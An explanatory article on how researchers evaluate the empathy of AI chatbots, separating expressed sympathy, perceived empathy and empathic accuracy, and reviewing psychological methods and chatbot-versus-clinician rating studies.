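# Telling expressed sympathy apart from accurate understanding when evaluating the empathy of AI models

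## What a score for empathy could be measuring

In everyday speech, empathy covers both understanding what another person feels and caring about it. Researchers who evaluate AI chatbots use the word with the same ambiguity. In a typical study, they show people a reply to somebody's personal trouble and ask how empathic it is. Replies from large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) often score above replies from doctors or other professionals. A high score may reflect kind wording, a correct grasp of the person's feelings, or both, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. Psychologists who study *empathic accuracy* instead check one person's guesses about another's thoughts and feelings against the other person's own account.

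Estimates of how many people bring personal troubles to chatbots depend on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to a chart from the same survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a much larger figure, 27% of adult internet users, but it includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Of that 27%, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters and 32% had discussed their feelings, or roughly 10% and 9% of all adult internet users, so the two surveys' results are closer than they first appear.

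### A layoff and two replies

In an invented case, a user writes to a chatbot: "They let me go on Thursday, after eleven years. Everyone keeps telling me how sorry they are. The strange thing is that I slept through the night for the first time in months. I haven't told my husband that part. What kind of person sleeps well the week she loses her job?"

She never says that she is relieved, but her good night's sleep suggests that she is. Her secrecy and her closing question suggest that she is ashamed of the relief.

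A warm reply might read: "I'm so sorry. Losing a job after eleven years is heartbreaking, and you must be grieving and scared about what comes next. Be gentle with yourself. You deserve all the support in the world right now." A plain reply might read: "It sounds like you're relieved to be out of there, and ashamed of being relieved. That may be why you haven't told your husband."

Suppose a researcher asks the user what she was feeling as she wrote, and she lists relief, shame about the relief, and some worry about money. The warm reply is right about the worry but wrong about the grief, and it does not mention what she was hinting at. It may also make her feel worse, because she has heard again what a decent person would be feeling. The plain reply offers no comfort, but it correctly identifies the two feelings that seem to have prompted her to write.

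If a panel of strangers were shown both replies and asked "How empathic is this reply, from 1 to 5?", the warm reply could easily win. It is full of concern, and its guess looks right to anyone who skims the message, since most people would expect someone who has lost a job of eleven years to be grieving. Nobody on the panel has seen her list, and some may find "ashamed" a blunt word to use to a stranger. Panellists who take the question to be about kindness can reasonably prefer the warm reply, but the panel's average is not evidence that this reply shows a better understanding of her.

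She may instead have slept because she was exhausted, and grief may be at the top of her list. In that case, the warm reply is right and the plain one is a clever misreading. Her message is the same either way, so reading it closely can't show which reply is accurate, and somebody has to ask her. A reply can also be both warm and accurate, as "I'm sorry this week has been so strange, and it's all right to be relieved" would be if she does feel relieved.

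### The several things called empathy

Part of the trouble is the word. Mark Davis, a psychologist at Eckerd College, and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for the field in *What we talk about when we talk about empathy*, a paper in press at a psychology journal. An article from their discipline's professional society, the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, sets out the proposal. Davis and colleagues keep "empathy" only as an umbrella term, for what they call the "empathy universe", and ask researchers to state their findings in terms of the narrower things under it:

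- *Perspective taking* means building an internal model of what another person thinks or feels.
- *Vicarious affect* occurs when the sight of someone's emotion sets off a similar emotion in the observer.
- *Sympathy* or *compassion* is concern for the other person's welfare, with a wish to relieve their suffering.

If a friend reads the layoff message and works out from the detail about sleep that the user is relieved, the friend has taken her perspective. If reading it distresses the friend, that is vicarious affect. If the friend wants her to be all right, that is sympathy. Each can happen without the others.

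On this definition, perspective taking is an activity that a person can do badly. There is also more than one way to do it. *What is Sympathy?*, a paper on emotions directed at other people, distinguishes imagining what the other person is experiencing from imagining what one would experience in that person's situation. Someone who loves their job and takes the second approach will imagine grief at losing it, and might well write the warm reply after honestly trying to take the other person's perspective.

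In *These Things Called Empathy* (2011), the social psychologist Daniel Batson counts eight distinct states that scholars have called empathy. They include knowing another person's thoughts and feelings, mimicking their posture, catching their emotion, feeling distressed at the sight of their distress, and feeling concern for them. Batson attributes this variety to researchers using one word to answer two questions: how a person can know what someone else is thinking and feeling, and what leads a person to respond with care to someone else's suffering. He argues that to feel concern for someone, a person must *believe* they know that person's state, because concern is a reaction to how the other seems to be faring. That belief can be false, so sincere sympathy can rest on a misunderstanding, though Batson adds that help based on a mistaken belief is likely to be misdirected.

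The *jingle fallacy*, one of two errors that Davis and colleagues attribute to loose vocabulary, is to assume that two different things are the same because they share a name. For example, in the literature Batson surveys, some scholars use "cognitive empathy" for knowing what another person feels, while another uses it for imagining oneself in the other's place, which may not produce any knowledge. A reader of chatbot evaluations commits the fallacy by treating a study of kind wording and a study of correct inference as findings about one ability because both have "empathy" in the title.

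The *jangle fallacy* is the reverse mistake of treating one thing as several because it has several names. Batson's list includes concern for someone in need, which writers have called pity, compassion, sympathetic distress, sympathy and empathic concern. Two teams could measure the same comforting phrases under two of these names and each miss the other's results.

An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a study in which members of the public, like researchers, disagreed about what "empathy" means. This is a problem for any study that relies on a single question about how empathic a reply is. One panellist may judge whether the writer seems to care, while another judges whether the writer has understood, and the researcher averages the two scores. Recruiting more panellists makes the average more stable but doesn't clarify what it measures.

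In the Elon survey, 1,000 people who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, including amusement, responded to more specific statements. Elon University reports that 55% agreed that AI validates their feelings, 43% that it understands them as a person, and 36% that it cares about their well-being. The margin of error was 3.68 percentage points (Rainie and Husser, 2026). These are users' impressions, so the 43% is not evidence that the chatbots understood anyone correctly. But the gaps show that a fair number of people distinguish validation from understanding when asked about each separately.

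Computer scientists who build models to detect or produce empathy in text also define it in different ways. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* points out that some define it by specific behaviours and others quite abstractly. The paper tested models adapted to one empathy task on tasks with a different theoretical basis, and found that the definitions, and how well the data fitted them, made a significant difference to performance. So a model that does well on one test of "empathy" may not do well on another.

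### Who supplies the standard

Davis advises being specific, and three terms cover most of the distinctions needed in evaluations of written replies. They differ in where the *criterion* comes from, which is the standard someone uses to score a reply or a guess. The *target* is the person whose thoughts or feelings are in question, here the user who lost her job.

*Expressed sympathy* consists of words of concern, comfort or validation in a reply, whether or not they fit what the target feels. Using only the reply, a coder with a list of what counts can mark "I'm so sorry" and "Be gentle with yourself" without knowing anything about the target or seeing the original message.

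*Perceived empathy* is how empathic a reply seems to the person who reads it. That reader may be the target or an *onlooker*, a rater who did not write the message being answered. Either way, the rating records the reader's impression. If the laid-off user finds the warm reply empathic, no outside fact can make her rating wrong as a measure of perceived empathy.

*Empathic accuracy* is how closely an inference about a person's thoughts or feelings matches that person's own report. *A scoping review of empathic accuracy* defines it as the ability to infer others' thoughts and feelings correctly as they unfold in real time. The same comparison works for a single written message if someone collects the writer's report.

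| Measure | Source of the criterion | Warm reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed sympathy | The text | Plenty | None |
| Perceived empathy | The reader | Probably high among onlookers; the target might differ | Probably lower among onlookers; the target might differ |
| Empathic accuracy | The target's report | Right on worry, wrong on grief, misses relief and shame | Right on relief and shame, misses worry |

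The target's report is the best criterion available for accuracy, but it can be wrong or incomplete. Batson complains that research on empathic accuracy tends to ignore the possibility that people are mistaken about their own states. In Batson's example, a friend who has lost her job says she is hurt and scared but not angry, though she may in fact be angry. The user in the layoff case might leave shame off her list because she has not noticed it or would rather not tell a researcher. A correct inference that she feels shame would then lose marks.

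None of these measures requires anyone to decide whether the writer of a reply felt something. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* notes that longstanding models of empathy centre on the empathiser's own embodied feeling. On those models, an AI system that feels nothing cannot empathise, but that dispute is about what should be called empathy. A coder can still count the comforting phrases in a chatbot's reply, a reader can rate the reply, and a researcher can compare the feelings it mentions with the target's list.

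### The statistics

Studies in this area report their results mostly in four statistics.

A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose 200 replies each have a rating from onlookers and an accuracy score based on the targets' reports. If the correlation between the two were 0.9, the ratings would be a decent stand-in for accuracy. At 0.3 they would be a poor one, because the ratings and accuracy scores would have only 9% of their variation in common (0.3 squared).

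Researchers also use correlations to score accuracy itself, but a correlation shows how closely an observer's guesses follow the ups and downs in the target's ratings and is unaffected by a constant error in level. If the target rates her relief at four moments as 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and an observer guesses 1, 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every guess is one point too low.

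The *standardised mean difference* expresses the gap between two group averages in units of the spread of scores:

standardised mean difference = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. If onlookers give the warm reply 4.2 on average and the plain reply 3.4, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the difference divided by the standard deviation is 0.8. This division lets researchers compare a study that used a five-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even a large difference leaves a lot of overlap. At 0.8, with bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen rating of the warm reply is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the plain one about 71% of the time. The result is also as ambiguous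 as the ratings it is calculated from, so 0.8 for perceived empathy means a large difference in impressions, whatever caused it.

*Precision* and *recall* suit cases where both the inference and the criterion are lists. Precision is the share of the feelings in the reply that the target also reported. Recall is the share of the feelings the target reported that also appear in the reply. The user listed relief, shame and worry about money. The warm reply mentions grief and fear about the future. If fear about the future counts as a match for worry about money, the reply's precision is 1 out of 2 and its recall is 1 out of 3. The plain reply mentions relief and shame, so its precision is 2 out of 2 and its recall is 2 out of 3.

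Researchers need both figures because either is easy to inflate alone. A reply that listed twelve emotions, including all of hers, would have perfect recall but a precision of only 3 out of 12, while a reply that made one safe guess could have perfect precision and miss most of what she felt. Both figures also depend on judgement. The scorer had to decide that fear about the future matches worry about money, and a stricter scorer would have given the warm reply zero for both. Her feelings are also weighted equally in both figures, so a reply that identified only the worry about money would score the same as one that identified only the relief.

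## How psychologists measure accurate understanding of another person

In the early 1990s, William Ickes and colleagues developed a procedure for scoring people's guesses about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Since then, psychologists have had coders decide, for example, whether "fear about the future" is close enough to "worry about money" to count as a match.

### Ickes's procedure

The procedure starts with a film of two people talking. In a typical set-up, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*, the researchers film them somewhere ordinary, such as a waiting room. Then:

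1. The target watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was.
2. A *perceiver*, the person whose accuracy the researchers want to measure, watches the same recording. It stops at the same points, and each time the perceiver writes down a guess at the target's entry.
3. Coders compare each guess with the entry and give it points for how well the two match.

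In the dyadic version of the test, the perceiver is the other person in the conversation, and both people may take both roles (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*). In the standard stimulus version, outsiders watch an earlier recording, so a researcher can give hundreds of perceivers the same test.

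Coders often use a three-point scale, and *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* gives its wording. A guess earns 0 for "different content from the actual thought or feeling", 1 for "similar, but not the same, content" and 2 for "essentially the same content". The overall score is the percentage of the available points that the perceiver earned:

empathic accuracy = 100 × points earned ÷ (2 × number of guesses)

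A full match earns 2 points, a near miss 1 and a failure 0, so a perceiver who makes ten guesses, with two full matches, three near misses and five failures, earns 7 points out of 20, or 35%. Because near misses earn points, a score of 20% can mean two full matches in ten guesses or four near misses in ten. Some teams score each guess from 0 to 3 instead, which makes the maximum for ten guesses 30 points.

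For *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) filmed pairs of students arguing about the most influential movies of the past ten years. At one point a target's entry was "BORED!" A perceiver's guess that the target was interested in the other person's explanation scored 0. A guess that the target was calm and just listening, with no emotion, scored 1. A guess that the target was uninterested, bored and uncomfortable scored the full 2, although the target had not mentioned discomfort. So coders can be lenient about extra feelings in a guess, which a precision score would penalize.

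Coders tend to agree with each other. In that study, two coders scored every guess, and their scores typically correlated at about 0.80 across the 16 test moments. In *The Role of Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Spouses' Support Interactions*, five judges scored each guess and the researchers used the average, which evens out differences between judges.

In Hall and Schmid Mast's test, 197 students guessed the thoughts and feelings of targets they had never met. They averaged 6.87 points out of 32, or 21%. To estimate chance performance, the researchers shuffled the guesses of 17 perceivers so that coders scored them against the wrong moments. These shuffled guesses averaged 1.89 points, or 6%. The students did well above chance but still missed most of what the targets had been thinking and feeling.

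Intimacy does not guarantee much higher accuracy. In the couples study, men averaged about 20% when inferring their partners' thoughts. Friends tend to be more accurate than strangers, and Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008) suggest in *It Takes Two* that shared knowledge makes a friend easier to read. At the low end, 326 white American students averaged only 9% when Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, asked them to guess the thoughts of men who had grown up in the Middle East.

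These percentages can't be ranked directly against each other, because some thoughts are much harder to guess than others. One man in the Hodges and Kezer study said aloud that he was trying to think of a word, and then reported that he had been thinking about a word in English. Another reported a thought about a personal motto while telling the interviewer that he didn't like to describe himself. Anyone would score low on a test full of thoughts like the second man's.

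Researchers have also used the procedure with films of therapy clients, and *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress* used it to compare clinicians' guesses with the reports of parents whose children had cancer. A professional qualification is weak evidence of accuracy, because Hodges and colleagues know of few interventions that make people better at inferring thoughts and feelings as they unfold, though feedback on past guesses may be an exception. A doctor's reply therefore can't serve as the correct answer when a study compares it with a chatbot's.

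### Rating feelings moment by moment

Scoring thousands of written guesses is slow. In 1992, Robert Levenson and Anna Ruef introduced a method that needs no coders, because the target and perceiver both answer in numbers.

Zaki and colleagues used a version of it. Fourteen targets talked on camera about the four most positive and four most negative events in their lives that they were comfortable describing. Each target then watched the films and moved a slider between 1 (extremely negative) and 9 (extremely positive) to show how they had felt at each moment. Later, 33 perceivers each watched 20 clips and used the same slider to show how they thought the target was feeling. The researchers averaged both sets of ratings over five-second stretches, which gave them two series of numbers for each viewing:

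accuracy = correlation between the target's series and the perceiver's series

Before correlating the two series of ratings, the researchers removed the part of each rating that carried over from the previous one. Feelings usually change slowly, and two series that both drift downwards for a few minutes will correlate even if the perceiver has noticed nothing in particular.

The average correlation was 0.47, which Zaki and colleagues call moderate accuracy. Individual results ranged from −0.82 to 0.99. At −0.82, the perceiver tended to think the target was feeling better when the target was feeling worse. Other researchers have since made the method more like real conversation. In *The Association Between Emotional Expressions and Empathic Accuracy*, one person told another about a good and a bad experience, for two minutes each, while the listener stayed silent but could smile or nod. Both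 then watched the recordings and rated the speaker's feelings.

A slider records only how good or bad someone feels. If the laid-off user from the invented case had told her story on camera, a perceiver could have followed every dip in her mood while believing that she was grieving, when she was ashamed. Ickes's coders would have marked that perceiver down. Hodges and colleagues report that in a study which used both methods, people's scores on the two were uncorrelated. This is only one study, but it is a reason not to assume that a finding from one method holds for the other. Making that assumption because both methods are said to measure "empathic accuracy" would be an example of the jingle fallacy.

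### Feeling empathic and being accurate

People's ratings of their own empathy had almost no correlation with their accuracy in two overlapping samples. In *It Takes Two*, Zaki and colleagues gave perceivers a questionnaire about how strongly they share other people's emotions, and the correlation between their scores and their accuracy was 0.04. It was −0.04 in a follow-up, *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy* (2009), in which Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner analysed 93 perceivers, including the original 33.

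The targets' self-descriptions predicted accuracy better. Targets rated their own expressiveness by answering questions such as whether people can easily see what they are feeling. These ratings correlated with perceivers' accuracy at 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Average accuracy was 0.34 even for the least expressive quarter of the clips. Perceivers who said they shared others' emotions were more accurate than other perceivers about the most expressive targets, but not about the least expressive ones.

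Higher self-rated empathy can even accompany lower accuracy. *Not As Good as You Think*, which used a similar slider test, found that people who generally experience more positive emotion rated their own empathy higher but performed worse on the test.

Psychologists have found little evidence for the "good judges" they once hoped to find, people who can read anybody, at least for thoughts and feelings that change from moment to moment. In Hodges and Kezer's data, differences between perceivers accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, differences between targets for 8%, and differences between thoughts for 11%. Most of the variation came from other sources, which could include particular pairings of perceiver and thought, as well as noise.

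Hodges and colleagues object to the name "empathic accuracy" because it implies that an accurate person must be a caring one. They prefer "thought-feeling accuracy". One of the earliest studies with Ickes's procedure found that people were more accurate about someone they found attractive, a motive other than concern for that person. People can also use an accurate reading to exploit someone. In another study, people became less accurate about what their partner was thinking when the partner was discussing how attractive other people were and they felt that this threatened the relationship. Accuracy seems to depend partly on what the perceiver wants to know or would rather not know.

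### Words, voice and face

A chatbot that receives a typed message has no access to the writer's face or voice. Psychologists have measured how much accuracy people lose under the same conditions.

Hall and Schmid Mast gave different groups of perceivers the same 16 moments as full video, sound alone, a written transcript or silent video. In their 2009 study, Zaki and colleagues made a similar comparison using the slider, but had no transcript group.

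| What perceivers received | Hall and Schmid Mast: points out of 32 | Zaki and colleagues: average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | 9.06 (28%) | 0.47 |
| Sound only | 8.86 (28%) | 0.31 |
| Transcript only | 6.12 (19%) | – |
| Silent picture | 4.15 (13%) | 0.21 |

People who read the transcript scored about two-thirds as high as people who watched the full video. Removing the picture but keeping the voice made almost no difference to the written guesses. The gap between the transcript and the silent video could have been chance, so the evidence that words matter comes from a broader comparison, in which the three groups that had the words averaged 8.01 points and the group that didn't averaged 4.15. In an earlier experiment, Gesn and Ickes (1999) filtered the sound until the words were unintelligible, and accuracy fell sharply even though perceivers could still see the target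 and hear the tone of voice.

Comparing perceivers' written guesses with targets' written entries may favor words, since a perceiver who borrows the target's vocabulary is more likely to match the entry. The slider avoids this problem, and sound still helped more than the picture. But the sound included tone of voice, so 0.31 isn't a figure for words alone. The picture also added much more in the slider study than in Hall and Schmid Mast's, perhaps because a face shows how good or bad someone feels more readily than what they are thinking about.

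A person's words help others infer what he is thinking, even though people leave a lot unsaid. Hodges and Kezer had coders rate how closely each target's private thought matched what he was saying at the time, and the average was only 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3. Even so, perceivers whose guesses stayed closer to the target's words were more accurate. The advantage was largest when targets were saying what they thought, but it remained when they weren't.

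The two-thirds figure is at best a rough guide to typed messages. A transcript of speech leaves out things the speaker was relying on, such as a sigh or a raised eyebrow, whereas a person typing to a chatbot knows that it will have only the words. There is also some evidence that troubles may be harder to read than good news without seeing the person's face. In the 2009 study, more expressive people showed more emotion in their faces and bodies when talking about bad events (a correlation of 0.57), but used hardly any more emotional language (0.05). With good events it was the other way round. So when people write about their troubles to get support, a reader who has only the words may lose much of what makes an expressive person easy to read.

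### Imagining and asking

The traditional advice for understanding somebody better is to put yourself in their shoes. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) first checked how many people believe this works. They told 336 people about an experiment in which one group took a test of how well they read other people, and another group took the same test while trying to adopt the other person's perspective. About 68% predicted that the perspective takers would do better, and only 16% predicted no difference.

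The researchers then ran 25 experiments. Participants tried to judge emotions from faces and postures, tell fake smiles from real ones, spot lies, and predict their spouses' preferences. Telling them to take the other person's perspective did not consistently improve their accuracy. If anything, accuracy fell slightly overall, while confidence sometimes rose.

Eyal and colleagues suggest that this happens because the instruction makes people rely less on their own point of view without giving them anything better to rely on. That point of view may have been quite a good guide. In an older study that the paper cites, spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them.

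A final experiment let people learn the other person's perspective by talking with them, and this did increase accuracy. *Through a Looking Glass Darkly* calls this "perspective getting" and recommends it as the most widely effective method. It also suggests that people are largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method, which may be why they still advise each other to imagine being in someone else's shoes.

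The experiments compare people who were told to imagine another person's view with people who were not, but some of the second group may have imagined it anyway. The results are therefore evidence that the instruction does not improve accuracy, but weaker evidence that imagining the other person's view does not. The advantage of asking is easier to explain, because an answer gives the perceiver new information.

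This is a problem for any test that scores a single reply. Suppose a third reply to the laid-off user was "What was it like to wake up on Friday after sleeping through?" It names no feeling, so its recall is zero and its precision can't be calculated. Yet once she answers, its writer might know more about her than the writer of either other reply.

### Being right about people in general

Someone who knows nothing about a particular person can often guess their feelings correctly from what people usually feel in that situation. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that this is a problem for accuracy scores.

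Social psychologists once made it a central project to find good judges of other people, partly to pick them for jobs such as therapist, as Zaki and Ochsner (2011) recount in *Reintegrating the Study of Accuracy Into Social Cognition Research*. In a typical study, a judge filled in a questionnaire as they thought another person had. Researchers took smaller gaps between the two sets of answers to mean that the judge had more "empathy" or "social sensitivity".

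Lee Cronbach, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, showed that this score mixes several things together. The argument appeared in a technical report, Cronbach (1954), *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, and then in a well-known article of 1955. Write e(p, q) for the judge's error about person p on question q, meaning the guess minus the person's own answer. In slightly simplified notation, Cronbach splits each error into four parts:

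e(p, q) = E + [E(p) − E] + [E(q) − E] + d(p, q)

Here E is the judge's average error over everybody and every question, E(p) is the average error about person p, E(q) is the average error on question q, and d(p, q) is whatever remains. The parts are constructed so that their average squares add up to the average squared error. Each has its own meaning:

- *Elevation*, E, reflects how the judge uses the scale. Someone who rates everything two points too high loses marks here, however well they understand people.
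- *Differential elevation*, E(p) − E, depends on whether the judge knows who gives higher answers overall.
- *Stereotype accuracy*, E(q) − E, depends on whether the judge knows which answers are common. A judge can do well on this part without having met any of the people.
- *Differential accuracy*, d(p, q), depends on whether the judge knows how this person departs from the usual pattern on this question.

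All four are measured as errors, so a smaller value is better. Only the last concerns what most people would call understanding an individual, and a judge can get a good total score without that understanding.

Cronbach also worked out how sharply a judge ought to distinguish between people. Say a teacher estimates pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of 16, and the estimates correlate with the real scores at r = 0.4. If the teacher has the average right and the estimates have a standard deviation of s, then:

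average squared error = s² + 16² − 2 × r × s × 16

The average squared error is smallest, at 215, when the spread of the teacher's estimates (s) is r × 16, or 6.4. A teacher who gives every pupil the class average (s = 0) has an error of 256. A teacher whose estimates are spread as widely as the real scores (s = 16) has an error of 307, which is worse than making no distinctions, even though the estimates contain information about who is cleverer. When scores are based on the size of errors, a judge can therefore score worse for paying attention to individuals. Cronbach cites evidence that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described a typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual.

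Zaki and Ochsner argue that Cronbach wanted researchers to separate the parts of accuracy and study them. Most researchers instead stopped studying accuracy for more than 25 years.

The problem remained after Ickes's procedure revived the field. In a study of new mothers, perceivers whose guesses fitted the stereotype (short of sleep, in love with the baby) were more accurate, because the mothers' thoughts often fitted it too. Hodges and Kezer later expected the reverse for their Middle Eastern targets, since they assumed that American stereotypes of them would be hostile and false. Again, the more stereotyped guesses were more accurate. The stereotypes students supplied were milder than expected, with 25 neutral themes, 18 negative and 16 positive.

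Shuffling the guesses, as Hall and Schmid Mast did, is only a partial safeguard. It shows that perceivers matched their guesses to particular moments, but a perceiver who writes "annoyed" whenever a target is losing an argument does that too, and might have written it about anybody. The slider method deals with more of Cronbach's list, because a correlation is unaffected by a constant error in level or by how widely the judge spreads the ratings. However, someone who knows how a story about a bereavement usually goes can still score well.

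### Normative and distinctive accuracy

Researchers who study first impressions of personality later turned the distinction into a regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several ingredients contributes to a result. The same formula works for feelings:

g(p, f) = a + N × m(f) + D × [x(p, f) − m(f)] + error

The perceiver's guess about person p and feeling f is g(p, f), and the person's own rating is x(p, f). The average rating of that feeling among people in the situation is m(f), and a is a constant. N measures *normative accuracy*, being right about how people in the situation usually feel. D measures *distinctive accuracy*, being right about how this person differs from the average. A D of 0 means the guesses don't change with these differences, and a D of 1 means a one-point difference in the person's rating changes the guess by one point on average.

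In a hypothetical example, five people who have just lost their jobs each rate their sadness and relief from 0 to 10. Four are sad and one, like the user in the invented case, is mostly relieved.

| | Sadness | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four sad people | 8 | 2 |
| The relieved person | 3 | 7 |
| Average of all five | 7 | 3 |

One perceiver pays no attention to the individuals. When asked for each person's main feeling, this perceiver says "sad" all five times and is right four times, for a score of 80%. When asked for ratings, the perceiver gives everybody 7 for sadness and 3 for relief. These ten ratings correlate with the real answers at 0.71, which looks like considerable insight, but the regression gives N = 1 and D = 0.

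A second perceiver rates all five people exactly right. A third realises that somebody is relieved but picks the wrong person, giving one of the sad people 3 and 7 and everyone else 8 and 2.

| Perceiver | Main feeling correct | Average squared error | N | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "sad" for everyone | 4 of 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifies the relieved person | 5 of 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Picks the wrong person as relieved | 3 of 5 | 10 | 1 | −0.25 |

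The perceiver who says "sad" for everyone scores higher than the one who looked for an exception and chose the wrong person. This is fair, since normative knowledge is real knowledge and often a sensible place to start with a stranger. But the 80% doesn't show that the perceiver, who missed the only unusual reaction, understood these five people. A language model's training text contains many accounts of losing a job, so a model could plausibly score this well on normative accuracy alone.

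Measuring distinctive accuracy also requires test cases in which some people don't feel what one would expect. If all five people had been equally sad, x(p, f) − m(f) would have been zero throughout, and nobody could have estimated D. A larger set of messages wouldn't help if everyone in it still felt what one would expect. Researchers also need a decent estimate of m(f). Here it comes from only five people, so the relieved one pulls it noticeably towards her own answers.

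### When the target's report is wrong

All of these methods treat the target's account as the right answer, so Batson's objection that people can be mistaken about their own feelings applies to every score in this section. Targets may also reconstruct what they felt or withhold some of it.

Reconstruction is a particular risk when targets watch a film of themselves, because someone who can't quite remember what they were feeling may infer it from the recording, much as a stranger would. Hall and Schmid Mast point out that this could bias the test towards words. Targets hear themselves talk and base their entries partly on what they said, which gives an advantage to perceivers who listened to the same words. The slider studies have the same risk, since their targets also listened to their own recordings before rating them.

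Some feelings are missing from the data because people hold them back. Targets in the slider studies chose events they were comfortable describing, and two of the fourteen then refused to let the researchers use their films.

Researchers try to limit these problems when collecting the reports. Hall and Schmid Mast told targets to write down only what they distinctly remembered from the conversation and to leave out anything that first occurred to them while watching. In the 2009 slider study, targets rated their films within 30 minutes of making them. The form for parents of children with cancer included instructions meant to reduce self-censorship.

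A more basic reason to rely on targets' own reports is that nobody else is a better source. Hodges and colleagues say the criterion more or less has to come from the target, because thoughts and feelings are subjective. An expert or a majority of observers can establish how the target comes across, but they could be confidently wrong about someone who sleeps well after losing her job. The reports also can't be pure noise, because strangers who have never seen them match them more often than shuffled guesses do. This is limited evidence that the reports are accurate, though, since a target who reconstructs a feeling from the film and a stranger who infers it from the same film could agree and both be wrong. Hall and Schmid Mast think that is unlikely to explain much, given their instructions, but accept that they can't rule it out.

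Random memory errors in targets' reports lower every perceiver's score, so with enough cases researchers can still compare two perceivers, such as a chatbot and a doctor. Guarded reports do more damage because they bias the comparison. If targets tend to leave out feelings like shame, replies that take their words at face value gain a consistent advantage, and adding more cases of the same kind only makes the wrong result look more certain.

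## Onlookers' ratings of AI and clinician replies

In the best-known comparisons between chatbots and clinicians, researchers take a question that a patient has posted online, collect one reply from a clinician and one from a chatbot, and ask onlookers how empathic each reply is. These studies don't use the target's own report, so the ratings measure perceived empathy. Chatbots usually score higher, but the gap varies a lot between studies and may partly reflect the conditions in which the clinicians wrote.

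### The first comparison

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues began this line of work with *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023). Privacy rules kept them from giving ChatGPT real messages between patients and their doctors, so they used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer strangers' medical questions and moderators check health professionals' credentials. They randomly selected 195 questions from October 2022 that a physician had answered. In December, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted each question into a new session and saved the reply.

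Three raters from a team of five health professionals, all coauthors of the paper, judged each pair of replies. They saw the question and the two replies, which were in random order and without phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" that would have revealed the source. They chose the better reply, then rated the quality of the information and "the empathy or bedside manner provided" on five-point scales.

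The raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 79% of 585 evaluations. Its replies averaged 3.65 for empathy, against 2.15 for the physicians'. About 45% of its replies were rated "empathetic" or higher, compared with under 5% of the physicians'. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. The study matters today mostly because many later researchers copied its design.

Ayers and colleagues averaged the raters' scores, a method they describe as suited to subjective outcomes with no ground truth, such as marks in figure skating. Averaging is reasonable for measuring an impression, but a patient who writes in alarm is usually afraid of something specific, and a researcher could in principle ask the patient what it is.

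One patient had splashed bleach in an eye and was worried about going blind. The physician's reply began "Sounds like you will be fine", then recommended flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. The chatbot began by saying it was sorry to hear about the bleach, explained at length how to rinse an eye, and mentioned in its last paragraph that blindness was unlikely. The raters gave the chatbot 4.67 for empathy and the physician 2.33, even though the physician was quicker to address the fear of blindness, which may have been the patient's main concern.

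Another patient had run into a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed the warning signs that would require a trip to the emergency room. The chatbot's reply, as printed in the paper, advises an examination, describes concussion, lists warning signs and tells the patient to rest, but it offers no sympathy and names no feeling. Raters gave it 4.67 for empathy and the physician's reply 2.33, although they thought the physician's information was slightly better. The raters may have been rewarding thoroughness or a gentler tone, both of which could fairly count as "bedside manner".

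### How large the gap is

By late 2024, there were enough similar comparisons to combine in a meta-analysis. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) covered 15 studies, and in 13 of them at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the humans. The reviewers could pool data from 13 studies, though not quite the same 13, and found a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). With a difference of that size, ChatGPT's reply would seem more empathic than the clinician's about 73% of the time.

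The average covers very different results. Howcroft and colleagues estimate that 97% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Seven of the pooled studies give an idea of the range:

| Who wrote the human replies | Standardised mean difference (positive favours AI) |
|---|---|
| Patient relations officers answering complaints | 2.08 |
| Volunteer physicians on Reddit (the Ayers study) | 1.91 |
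| Specialists on a German question-and-answer site | 1.44 |
| Nurses at an outpatient reception desk | 0.79 |
| Physicians, nurses and other staff messaging their own patients | 0.48 |
| Neurologists answering four common questions | 0.15 |
| Dermatologists messaging their own patients | −0.99 |

The nine studies of GPT-4 averaged 1.03. Based on their published spread, another similar study could plausibly find anything from no difference to a little over 2. So 0.87 is a poor guide to what a particular hospital would find in its own comparison.

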